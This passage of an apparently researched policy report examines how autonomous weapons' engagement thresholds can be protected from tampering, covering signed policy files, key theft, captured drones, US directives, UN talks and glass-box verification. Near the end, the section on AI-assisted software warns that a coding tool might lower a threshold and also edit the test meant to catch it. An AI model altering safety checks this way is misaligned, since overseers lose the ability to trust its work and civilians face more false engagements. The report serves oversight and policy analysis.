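|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
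| Any two of five | 99.95% | 0.10% |

The always/never conflict also affects how many people should be able to approve a change. If each change needs two signatures, going from two approvers to five almost eliminates delays from absence, but makes it about ten times as likely that thieves get enough keys. It also lets a commander who wants a bad threshold ask five people until he finds two who agree. Three approvers seem a reasonable compromise for most weapons, if the rule requires one signature from the test organisation.

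When the army discovers that a key has been stolen, it has to make its weapons stop accepting that key. It can do this by signing a new list of approvers with a master key, which it keeps offline and uses only for this purpose. Weapons in storage or behind enemy lines will not receive the list, so a thief with enough keys could still make them accept a new file, though the file's settings would still have to fall within the permitted range. Someone who steals the master key could appoint himself and a friend as approvers, so using it should require more people than an ordinary change does.

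Two approvers who conspire can lower the threshold to 0.90 but no further. They could do more damage by changing other entries in the policy file, for instance by drawing the permitted area around a town or adding buses to the target types. The built-in limits therefore have to include a list of target types that no policy file can extend, and perhaps a list of areas that no policy file can permit.

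Under this design, an unauthorised change requires more people, time and records. No check on the weapon will stop a conspiracy that includes the people who write the software and set its limits. The design also can't protect civilians from an army whose leaders have decided to accept more false engagements.

### Captured weapons and lost links

Captors can't use the public keys stored in a drone to sign a new threshold, but the drone also needs its own secret key to sign attestation records. This key should be different in each drone, so that anyone who extracts it can impersonate only that drone.

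A signature cannot stop captors with enough time from replacing the computer, keeping the airframe and explosives, and installing their own software. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) allows for this limit by defining use control as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Some nuclear weapons have a system that automatically destroys critical components when it detects unauthorised access, and some let a crew disable the warhead by hand. A cheap drone is unlikely to have either, but it could encrypt its memory and erase the key when someone opens the case. This would also hide the model from an enemy trying to learn how to fool it.

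Some permissive action links (PALs) disable a nuclear weapon after too many wrong codes, which is suitable because a failure to detonate is much safer than an unauthorised detonation. If an air defence battery had the same feature, an enemy could disable it by sending invalid policy files. It is better for a battery to refuse each invalid file and keep its current policy, provided the crew is told about the refusals and slows down repeated attempts.

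A drone without a communications link can't receive notice that the army has withdrawn a threshold, or refer a failed integrity check to an operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that lost communications are the strongest military case for autonomy and also the situation in which no person can step in. The army can then control the drone only through the policy file it loaded before launch. That file should expire soon after the planned end of the flight, and a drone that loses permission because of a failed integrity check should not regain it until it lands.

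### Urgent changes and safe states

A commander under attack may not have time to find two approvers. If the only official procedure takes six hours, crews will look for an unofficial one, and designers may come under pressure to add an override.

Most urgent changes are foreseeable, so the approvers could sign a policy file in advance with several sets of conditions, such as a threshold of 0.97 near a road that civilians use and 0.95 in an empty training area. The crew could then switch between these sets in seconds but could not add another. All the sets should be in the same version of the file, because if each had its own version number, the counter would stop the crew from returning to an earlier one. The drone should also check the conditions it can measure, so that nobody can choose the setting for an empty area while it is over the road.

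Following Arkin, the design should let one operator, without anyone's approval, stop a truck-hunting drone from attacking. The crew of an air defence battery should be able to stop a particular engagement just as quickly, but should need approval to raise the threshold permanently.

The safe state depends on the weapon and on what has failed. *ECM Contracts* (2026) proposes that each module of a robot should declare in advance how it can fail, which safe state it returns to, how it stops and when it hands over to a person. A weapon's designers could do the same for each check:

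- If the drone refuses a new policy file, it keeps the current one until that expires.
- If the loaded threshold is wrong before launch, the drone will not arm, and maintainers treat tampering as a possible cause.
- If the same check fails in flight, the drone stops attacking and flies to a place that the crew chose before launch, or comes down in the emptiest area it can reach.
- If an air defence battery's check fails, it alerts the operator and attacks only targets that he approves.

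The instruction for a drone in flight is the least satisfactory, because an intruder who has altered the threshold may also have altered the navigation. A simple device that physically disconnects the detonator would help, but a falling drone can still hurt people. If the battery's operator has too little time, a second computer with its own, independently checked copy of the approved policy could take over.

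The army should decide before the weapon enters service which failures it can accept, and testers should trigger each one to see whether the weapon does what the designers promised.

### What already exists

Most of the parts are ordinary products. Phones and computers check signatures on their software when they start, and many block a return to an older version. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most modern office computers, follows an international standard. It stores keys, keeps counters that only go up and signs records of what the computer has loaded. Banks keep signing keys in similar protected devices. Web browsers rely on public logs, linked by hashes, to expose false website certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has described what a signed update for a small device should contain, including a rising version number, the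 type of device and an expiry time.

Even cheap drones could adopt parts of this design. Nvidia's documentation for the Jetson Orin, the minicomputer found in the Russian drones, covers signed start-up software and disk encryption. The builders of the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia evidently left the memory unencrypted, perhaps because they did not expect the drones to survive.

Existing military practice covers other parts of the design. Coded locks and two-person control have protected nuclear weapons for decades, although the Department of Defense says that not every weapon has every feature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, which separates critical from non-critical software, along with runtime assurance and deliberate tests of attacks and failures. As guidance, it does not oblige a programme to use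 any of these methods.

Arkin's governor remained a partial prototype in simulation, and Oktenli's recovery rule is a proposal. No army has publicly described an autonomous weapon that enforces a permitted range on its confidence threshold, or one that ties each approval to a model, an area and an expiry time, though some may have such weapons in secret. The range check and version counter would need only a few lines of code and a suitable chip, so an army could add them long before it had organised its approvers, keys and outside readers.

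## United States rules on autonomous weapons and changes to them

American policy already requires parts of this design in general terms. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires protection against tampering and new tests after a weapon changes. But neither the directive nor the Pentagon's public rules on anti-tamper protection and AI testing mention engagement thresholds. Whether lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 needs a new review therefore depends on how officials interpret broader terms such as "modification".

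### The version in force

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

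Searches as late as December 2026 found no published update. The Pentagon may have written one without releasing it, but the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rule in force. Even if an update is published, some of the new policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the previous update, in 2023, consisted of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. One of those refinements matters for thresholds. The 2012 text required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

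Someone who lowers a threshold does not take control of the weapon, which still flies the route its crew gave it. A designer could have argued that the 2012 wording did not cover such a change, but the change is clearly a form of interference. It is less clear who counts as an unauthorised party. A maintainer with a valid account is authorised to work on the weapon, even if nobody authorised him to change the threshold.

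### What the directive requires

Designers must give each weapon anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that suit the harm a mistaken attack or outside interference could cause. A drone that attacks vehicles near towns should therefore have stronger protection than one that attacks warships far out at sea. The armed services choose the mechanisms, so one programme's staff might build signed settings and a separate compartment for the threshold, while another's might argue that a password is enough.

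The directive requires that the relevant staff be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources. A log of threshold changes would help meet this requirement, but the directive does not call for one.

If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or request operator input. The 2012 version mentioned only the time limit. This requirement provides a safe state of the kind described earlier, but it does not protect against a lowered threshold. If the threshold stored in the weapon's memory has been lowered to 0.60, an object scoring 0.70 meets every condition, so the weapon will not stop or request input.

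Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. In the first review, the officials check that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" and its other measures account for risks to non-targets. The threshold is part of that logic, so the officials could reasonably ask what it is and who may change it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported the department's silence on these reviews, and outsiders cannot tell whether any approval has specified a threshold.

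The main exemption from the senior review is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. A Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles would probably qualify, even though the Tornado's crew died because a battery mistook their aircraft for a missile. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

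Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that its owners can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement can conflict with tamper protection, because a weapon that is easy to reprogram may also be easy to tamper with. Signed policy files reduce the conflict because the approvers can change the settings quickly and nobody else can change them.

### What the anti-tamper directive protects

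The Department of Defense has a separate directive on tampering, number 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). It covers only "critical program information", roughly the technology that gives American weapons their advantage. It aims to stop an enemy who obtains a weapon from copying it or working out how to defeat it. Its definition of anti-tamper includes the "alteration of a system", but only as a result of reverse engineering, which means taking something apart to learn how it works.

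The directive would therefore apply to a captor who studies a drone's software and then rewrites its threshold, but less well, if at all, to an operator, maintainer or commander, who can change the threshold without reverse engineering the software.

A programme could classify the threshold as critical information, since an enemy who knew it could design camouflage that keeps scores just below it. However, keeping the threshold secret does not ensure that it is correct.

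In its requirement for anti-tamper mechanisms, Directive 3000.09 cites the department's rules on cybersecurity and system safety rather than 5200.47E. Those rules are better suited to protecting thresholds because cybersecurity includes the integrity of data. A programme that follows only 5200.47E on anti-tamper could encrypt its model and pass its anti-tamper evaluation while still letting anyone with a maintenance laptop change the threshold.

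Some of the procedures in 5200.47E would also be useful for settings. Each anti-tamper plan must cover secret key management where applicable, and people from outside the programme must evaluate the protection. The Pentagon could extend both requirements to policy files without creating a new process.

The June memorandum comes closer to forbidding unauthorised changes. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This would cover a supplier who secretly changed a weapon's threshold in an update, which resembles what the Pentagon said it feared in its dispute with Anthropic. The clause does not cover changes by soldiers or officials. It also does not specify whose approval counts, so a supplier might satisfy it with the consent of a junior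 programme officer.

### How the Pentagon tests weapons that use AI

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as most target-recognition models do, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

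Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It should include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also test the model as part of the complete weapon, which is the only kind of test that would show a changed threshold.

A programme's test strategy must include measures such as precision (the share of objects the model labels as targets that are targets) and recall (the share of real targets that it finds). For a weapon that attacks above a certain score, both figures depend on the threshold, and both changed sharply in the invented example near the start of this report when the threshold fell to 0.60. Testers therefore have to choose a threshold before they can report these results, but the manual does not require them to record it or to test the values on either side of it.

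The manual lists ways testers should attack the AI: poisoning its training data, fooling it with misleading inputs, and extracting information from it by questioning or other means. None of these attacks changes a setting such as the engagement threshold. A separate cyber test might cover such a change if its planners recognised the threshold as critical.

After a weapon enters service, testers must support the evaluation of changes in its performance, for instance after a model update. The programme manager writes the criteria for when new tests are needed. This gives a lot of discretion to someone whose job is to deliver the weapon on time. A careful manager could list any change to the engagement threshold as a criterion, but no rule requires this.

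Testers must also support ways to return a weapon in service to an earlier version if it performs badly. If the weapon has a version counter, the approvers would have to sign the old settings again under a new version number, and they could keep a signed file ready for emergencies.

### From 0.95 to 0.90

Suppose the weapon in the invented example attacks 78% of targets and 0.5% of other objects when its threshold is lowered from 0.95 to 0.90. Among 1,000 objects, 50 of them targets, it would attack 39 targets instead of 35, and 4.75 non-targets instead of 1.9. If attacking one non-target still counts as much as missing 19 targets, the total harm roughly doubles, from the equivalent of 51 missed targets to 101. A change of 0.05 looks so small on a settings screen that a unit might not ask whether it needs a review.

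The testing rules give the strongest reason to think that the directive covers changes to engagement thresholds. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised "operating state" also needs additional tests if DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, directs them. The directive defines an operating state as a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the system's status. A threshold stored in memory arguably fits this definition, though the drafters may have had in mind modes such as searching, tracking and attacking. Even if they did, the threshold helps determine when the weapon moves from tracking to attacking, and changing how it moves between states may require a new test of the whole system.

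The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how large the test must be, and a modest one might be enough. The model gives every test image the same score as before, so testers who kept the original scores can count how many objects lie between 0.90 and 0.95. That should take an afternoon rather than months. But there may be too few such objects. In the invented example, a test with 1,500 non-targets would include only four or five with scores in that range, and the true rate of such scores could easily be half or twice the measured one. Testers would then need more images, preferably of things that look somewhat like trucks.

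Lowering the threshold is less likely to require a new senior review. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, so that they fall outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Lowering the threshold does not change the missions, environments or types of target. Most engineers would say that it changes an input to the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself, though one could argue otherwise.

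Legal reviews apply to the "modification" of a weapon, which need not be substantial. Whether changing an engagement threshold counts as a modification may depend on how the weapon is designed. If operators can choose the threshold from a menu, a lawyer may regard setting it to 0.90 as ordinary use of a weapon already reviewed. If the threshold is fixed in the software, changing it requires a new version, which looks much more like a modification. The effect on people near the target is the same in both cases. A programme could therefore avoid later legal reviews by making more of the weapon adjustable, which would also give more people the chance to adjust it.

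The table gives the most likely answers under the 2023 directive for a weapon that has been through senior review. These answers are interpretations, because the Pentagon has published no ruling on such a case.

| Change | New senior review | New legal review | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 in the settings | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, but possibly small |
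| The same change in the program | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| New recognition model | If it differs substantially | Probably | Yes |
| Move from open desert to a town | Yes, unless the approval covers towns | Probably | Yes |
| Buses added to the target types | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes |

Commanders must also use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with the weapons' design, testing and certification, even if the weapons are exempt from senior review. This requirement may matter more in practice than any of the reviews. If testers examined a weapon only at a threshold of 0.95, a commander who sets it to 0.90 is using the weapon in a way that nobody tested. But the commander may not know which thresholds the testers tried, and the directive does not require anyone to tell him.

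The Pentagon could remove most of this uncertainty without rewriting the directive. A weapon needs a new senior review when it falls outside the scope of its approval, so the approving officials could define that scope precisely. An approval might cover model 7 at thresholds from 0.94 to 0.99 against military trucks in open desert. A threshold of 0.90 would then clearly fall outside the approval, whatever counts as an algorithm. The weapon's software should reject any threshold outside the approved range.

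The word "threshold" appears once in the directive's policy text, but in another sense. The official in charge of research must oversee priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. Such a minimum might limit a weapon's rate of false engagements, which would indirectly limit how low its engagement threshold could be set. A limit on errors would be useful because it still makes sense when a new model gives different scores.

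### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Different rules apply to weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Hegseth issued a memo in late September 2026 to speed up their approval, and a corrected copy dated 5 November. Under the memo, the department reportedly does not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the corrections, which concern legal reviews. Military organisations now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, instead of through a deputy general counsel. Nothing in the article suggests that the rule on safety reviews changed.

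If the rule is as reported, lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 could escape review in two ways. An official might decide that the configuration is the same because the software version is the same, although engineers normally count settings as part of a configuration. Or the official might accept that the change is material but deny that it creates a new risk. A counter-drone weapon set to 0.95 might already mistake a small civilian aircraft for an enemy drone, and at 0.90 it would only do so more often. Read strictly, the rule would not treat a greater chance of the same mistake as a new risk. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring a review for any change that creates a new risk or increases a known one.

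Officials must also record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This is reasonable, because delay can get people killed and would otherwise go unrecorded. But it means that an officer who asks for two more days of tests appears in a report, while one who immediately approves a lower threshold does not. A fairer record would also include the expected number of false engagements at the new threshold, so that superiors could compare the two risks.

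### Changes that an AI system writes

Programmers increasingly use AI to write software, and an AI coding tool might change a threshold while fixing something else. Under a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Teams must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, give it the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and record the models and versions they used.

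If a coding tool lowered a weapon's engagement threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, a person would have to approve the change, provided the programme had classified the threshold as safety-critical. This requirement would not apply if a programmer typed 0.90 himself. It also may not apply if the tool edited a policy file, since an official could regard the file as data rather than code.

The reviewer might miss the change even when the rule applies. A tool can produce thousands of lines of code in a day, and a threshold takes up four characters. Human approval can also be hasty. If the officers' accounts are right, analysts approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that the review requirement extends to automated tests written by AI. This is sensible because a tool that changes the threshold might also update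 the test that should have caught the change. An automatic comparison with the approved policy file would be more reliable than a tired reviewer, and would work equally well whether a person or a tool had made the change.

### Delay as a danger, and haste as one

Hegseth and his officials regard slow approval as a danger to American forces. Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The office preparing the new command is also to try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing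 and fielding (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

Their case is strongest for defensive weapons. If enemy drones have a new shape that a base's defences score at 0.92, the defences won't engage them at a threshold of 0.95, and people on the base may die while a committee considers lowering it to 0.90. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue more broadly that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. However, they want the United States to gain its experience in training and exercises, and to evaluate systematically how the weapons fail. Their argument supports testing sooner and more often, but gives little support to skipping tests.

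Bondar and Mande would also make the directive apply more clearly to software that selects targets and commands many weapons. They think that the definition of an autonomous weapon already covers such software, but that people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. Others, including Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefer a smaller change. Whether the directive clearly covers this software matters for thresholds because a command program might apply a single threshold to hundreds of drones. Lowering it would affect all of them, even though each drone would still pass its own integrity check.

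Critics fear that weapons will be updated faster than they can be reviewed. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that weakening the directive's safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also suggested that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon to kill civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An intruder with this aim would need to cause only one false engagement there.

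Gallego warned about a hypothetical update and cited no case of such manipulation. The evidence is stronger that the Pentagon lacks the staff to carry out its existing checks. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that promotes the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon needs new tests, and a programme that does not monitor its weapons will not learn that a threshold has changed.

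The two sides have less to disagree about over thresholds than over new weapons. If a policy file contained several thresholds tested and signed in advance, a base under attack could switch from 0.95 to 0.90 without skipping a review. The delay that officials complain about would arise only for a value nobody had foreseen, and such a value most needs testing because no one yet knows what the weapon would attack at that setting.

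## International rules and the problem of checking another state's software

The Pentagon's rules bind only American forces. Common rules for other armies would have to come from international law. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. They agree in general terms that states should consider safeguards against hacking, but more than ten years of talks have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons. The parties also have not agreed on how to check the settings in one another's weapons.

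### What states have agreed about tampering

When the parties set up a formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons in late 2016, they noted that the "risks posed by cyber operations" needed further consideration. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that almost no experts took part in both these talks and the UN's separate talks on cyber operations. As a result, people who understood hacking mostly did not meet with people who understood weapons law.

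In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" (feeding a system false data). This covers both an intruder who edits an engagement threshold and an enemy who fakes satellite signals. But states are only expected to consider safeguards, so a defence ministry could comply even if it considered signed settings and rejected them as too expensive.

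From 2024 to 2026 the experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. The version dated 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention hacking. In the closest clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own "mission parameters", for example by learning during a mission, without human intervention. A threshold is presumably a mission parameter, so the clause would stop a weapon from lowering its own threshold, but it would not cover a maintainer or intruder who lowers it, because that is human intervention. The drafters could close this gap by ruling out any change that the responsible commanders have not approved, whether the weapon or a person makes it.

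Another clause in the same draft says that states should review any deliberate modification that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This wording suits thresholds better than the American directive's, because it depends on what a change does and not on whether an engineer would call it a change to the algorithm. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 more than doubled the false engagements, which would probably count as a significant impact.

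The text changed again before the experts adopted it on 4 September 2026. The day before, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said a new draft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is not obviously clearer, since officials could still disagree about whether a change of 0.05 is material.

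Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to reliability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, would have been the natural basis for requiring a log of threshold changes. Neither the chair's explanation nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a new clause on hacking.

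### The dispute over a binding treaty

The CCW's review conference had to decide in November whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria had argued in September that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

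At the same September meeting, Russia said that existing humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this approach, each army would decide who may lower an engagement threshold and whether the change must be recorded.

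Russia is right that existing law already forbids armies to attack civilians, whatever their weapons' thresholds. But it includes little about who may change a setting or what evidence must be kept. A binding treaty would fill that gap only if it covered those subjects, and the September cuts suggest that it might not.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference had gone. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and, according to Anews, can also recommend whether it should be binding. A treaty therefore remains possible, but any party can still block one.

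The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. In a working paper for the experts' last session, it also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are inherently military things such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A petrol station can become a military objective if an army refuels there, but it is not one by nature, so the rule would have excluded the target in Zaporizhzhia.

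That restriction would also make thresholds more meaningful. A camera can provide good evidence that something is a tank, but a high score for "petrol station" does not show whether the military buys petrol there.

### Whether a new threshold needs a legal review

Many states already have a binding duty to examine new weapons. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. Some lawyers argue that the duty binds every state as customary law, but CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* notes that others disagree.

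Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon and does not mention modifications, but Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* describes the duty to review as applying before a state develops, buys or modifies a weapon. On that reading, whether changing a number in a policy file requires a review depends on whether the change modifies the weapon or is only a way of using it.

There is a good argument for treating a change to a threshold as use of the weapon. Soldiers constantly change settings, such as the delay on a fuse, and are not expected to get a legal review of the weapon each time. Other rules, including the duty to take precautions, govern individual attacks. If every setting required an Article 36 review, reviewers would have to approve individual missions, when their job is to review weapons.

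The argument is weaker for an autonomous weapon's threshold. A soldier who sets a fuse still chooses the target, whereas the threshold helps determine what the weapon attacks when no person is choosing. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.60 reduced the share of attacks that hit real targets from 95% to about half. A lawyer who approved the weapon based on the 95% figure has not assessed how it performs at the lower threshold.

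A sensible compromise, also suggested for American senior reviews, would be to approve a tested range of thresholds for a particular model and type of area. Only a value outside that range would require a new legal review.

Article 36 offers less protection against unauthorised alteration, because someone who tampers with a weapon will not submit the change for legal review. Reviewers also normally judge a weapon by its intended use. But the December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a state cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A reviewer could reasonably argue that this prohibition covers a weapon whose threshold anyone with a maintenance laptop can change.

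States carry out these reviews themselves and have no duty to publish them. On the last day of the September session, Türkiye insisted that the experts' report must not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. A state may therefore review every threshold carefully and still give its rivals no evidence of it.

### Protecting a threshold and proving it to a rival

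An army protecting its own engagement thresholds looks for intruders, careless staff and officers who exceed their authority. It can open its weapons and compare every file with the approved version. It also controls the signing keys, so it knows what a valid signature means.

A rival state has none of these advantages, and it suspects the army itself. If the army's approvers sign a threshold of 0.60, the signatures are genuine and the weapon passes every integrity check. Two approvers, a version counter and a permitted range do not reassure the rival, because the army chose the approvers and wrote the software that enforces the range.

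The rival also can't learn much from the threshold alone. One state's model may give a score of 0.95 only to obvious trucks, while another's gives it to half the vehicles on a road. A treaty that required every weapon to use a threshold of at least 0.95 would therefore allow very different rates of false engagement. A state could also keep the threshold at 0.95 and change the calibration so that all the scores rise. To show that its weapon behaves as before, the state would have to prove that the model, calibration, program and threshold are all unchanged.

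The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon makes checking even harder. As the chair explained it, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that normally waits for an operator could meet the definition if it can also attack without one, but that ability may not be visible from outside.

### Gubrud and Altmann's glass box

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed the problem of checking another state's software in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that favours a ban. Their proposed treaty would let states keep weapons that need a person's decision for each attack. But such a weapon may already find, track and rank targets by itself and wait only for a human "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous "could be as simple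 as throwing a (software) switch".

The two physicists thought that verifying that a weapon's software contains no such option was virtually impossible, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed instead to check whether a person had ordered an attack after it raised suspicion.

The operator's console would record the images and other data on the screen, video that includes the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the commander, which might be stored on physical keys needed to use the weapon. The state would keep the part of the recording that covers the order and the moments just before it.

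A small device called a glass box would store a hash of that recording and the time of the order. Everyone could examine its hardware and software, unlike those of a black box. Another glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, note the time and store a hash of the weapon's own data. The console would also send its hash and time to the weapon, as evidence that the two were in contact.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically, check that the boxes worked and copy their contents. They would not normally view the recordings.

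| Evidence | Who holds it | What inspectors can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Video, screen data, commands and identity codes | The state | Nothing, unless an inquiry asks for them |
| Hash of the recording | The treaty organisation | Whether a recording produced later is the original |
| Time of the order | The treaty organisation | When someone, or something, gave the order |
| Time of the shot | The treaty organisation | Whether the shot came after the order |

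Suppose a remotely operated aircraft destroys a bus, and a rival alleges that the aircraft chose the target by itself. The console's glass box shows an order at 14:03:12, and the aircraft's shows a missile launch at 14:03:20. The organisation asks for the recording and calculates its hash. If this matches the hash made at the time of the attack, the state has not edited the recording since, and inspectors can see what the operator saw and did.

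The recording could also expose a careless operator, for example by showing that he looked at the bus for only one second before approving the attack. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish civilians from combatants without relying on the machine's assessment. Officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would probably not have met that standard.

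Gubrud and Altmann's proposal does not mention engagement thresholds, but a state could add the policy file to the recording. That would matter most for the weapons they would exempt from the ban, which are defensive systems that intercept missiles or shells faster than a person could decide to fire. A person supervises such a system but may not order each shot, so the stored criteria largely determine what it attacks.

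### What the codes give away

Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the organisation's database would obtain "only strings of gibberish". The hashes would be gibberish, but the times stored with them would show how often a state attacks and when its operators are busiest, which an enemy would like to know during a war. The glass box could instead release one combined hash per day, including days without attacks. The state would then reveal an individual time only if an inquiry asked about it.

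A short policy file creates another problem. If an inspector knew everything in the file except a threshold with two decimal places, he could calculate the hash for each of the 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matched. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number r before calculating the hash:

code = H(policy file, r).

The state keeps r secret until it has to produce the file, so the inspector can't test guesses about its contents before then. The inspector can then use r to confirm that the state has not swapped the file.

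A state could go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could prove that the hidden threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.99 without disclosing the exact value. However, the proof covers only the number in the file, and the weapon may have used a different one.

### False records

A hash shows that a recording has not changed since the glass box received the hash, but not that the recording was genuine. A state could let software give the "go" signal and supply the console with fabricated video of an operator's hands, which is much easier to produce now than in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge.

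The time stamps prevent a state from inventing a human operator after an autonomous attack. If the state learns an hour later that it hit a bus, it cannot then make up an operator, because the organisation would expect a hash from before the shot. The state would have to prepare its deception before every autonomous attack and keep the programmers and crews involved quiet.

Thresholds are easier to falsify. The weapon could report a threshold of 0.95 to the glass box while using 0.60, and the box would store a hash of the wrong number. Attestation by a security chip might expose this, but a rival state would have to trust a chip that the suspected state had installed. The suspected state would be equally reluctant to accept a rival's chip, which might contain a hidden transmitter. The most plausible answer is a chip with an open design that both sides can examine, as with the glass box, though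 each side would still have to check that the manufacturer had built it as designed.

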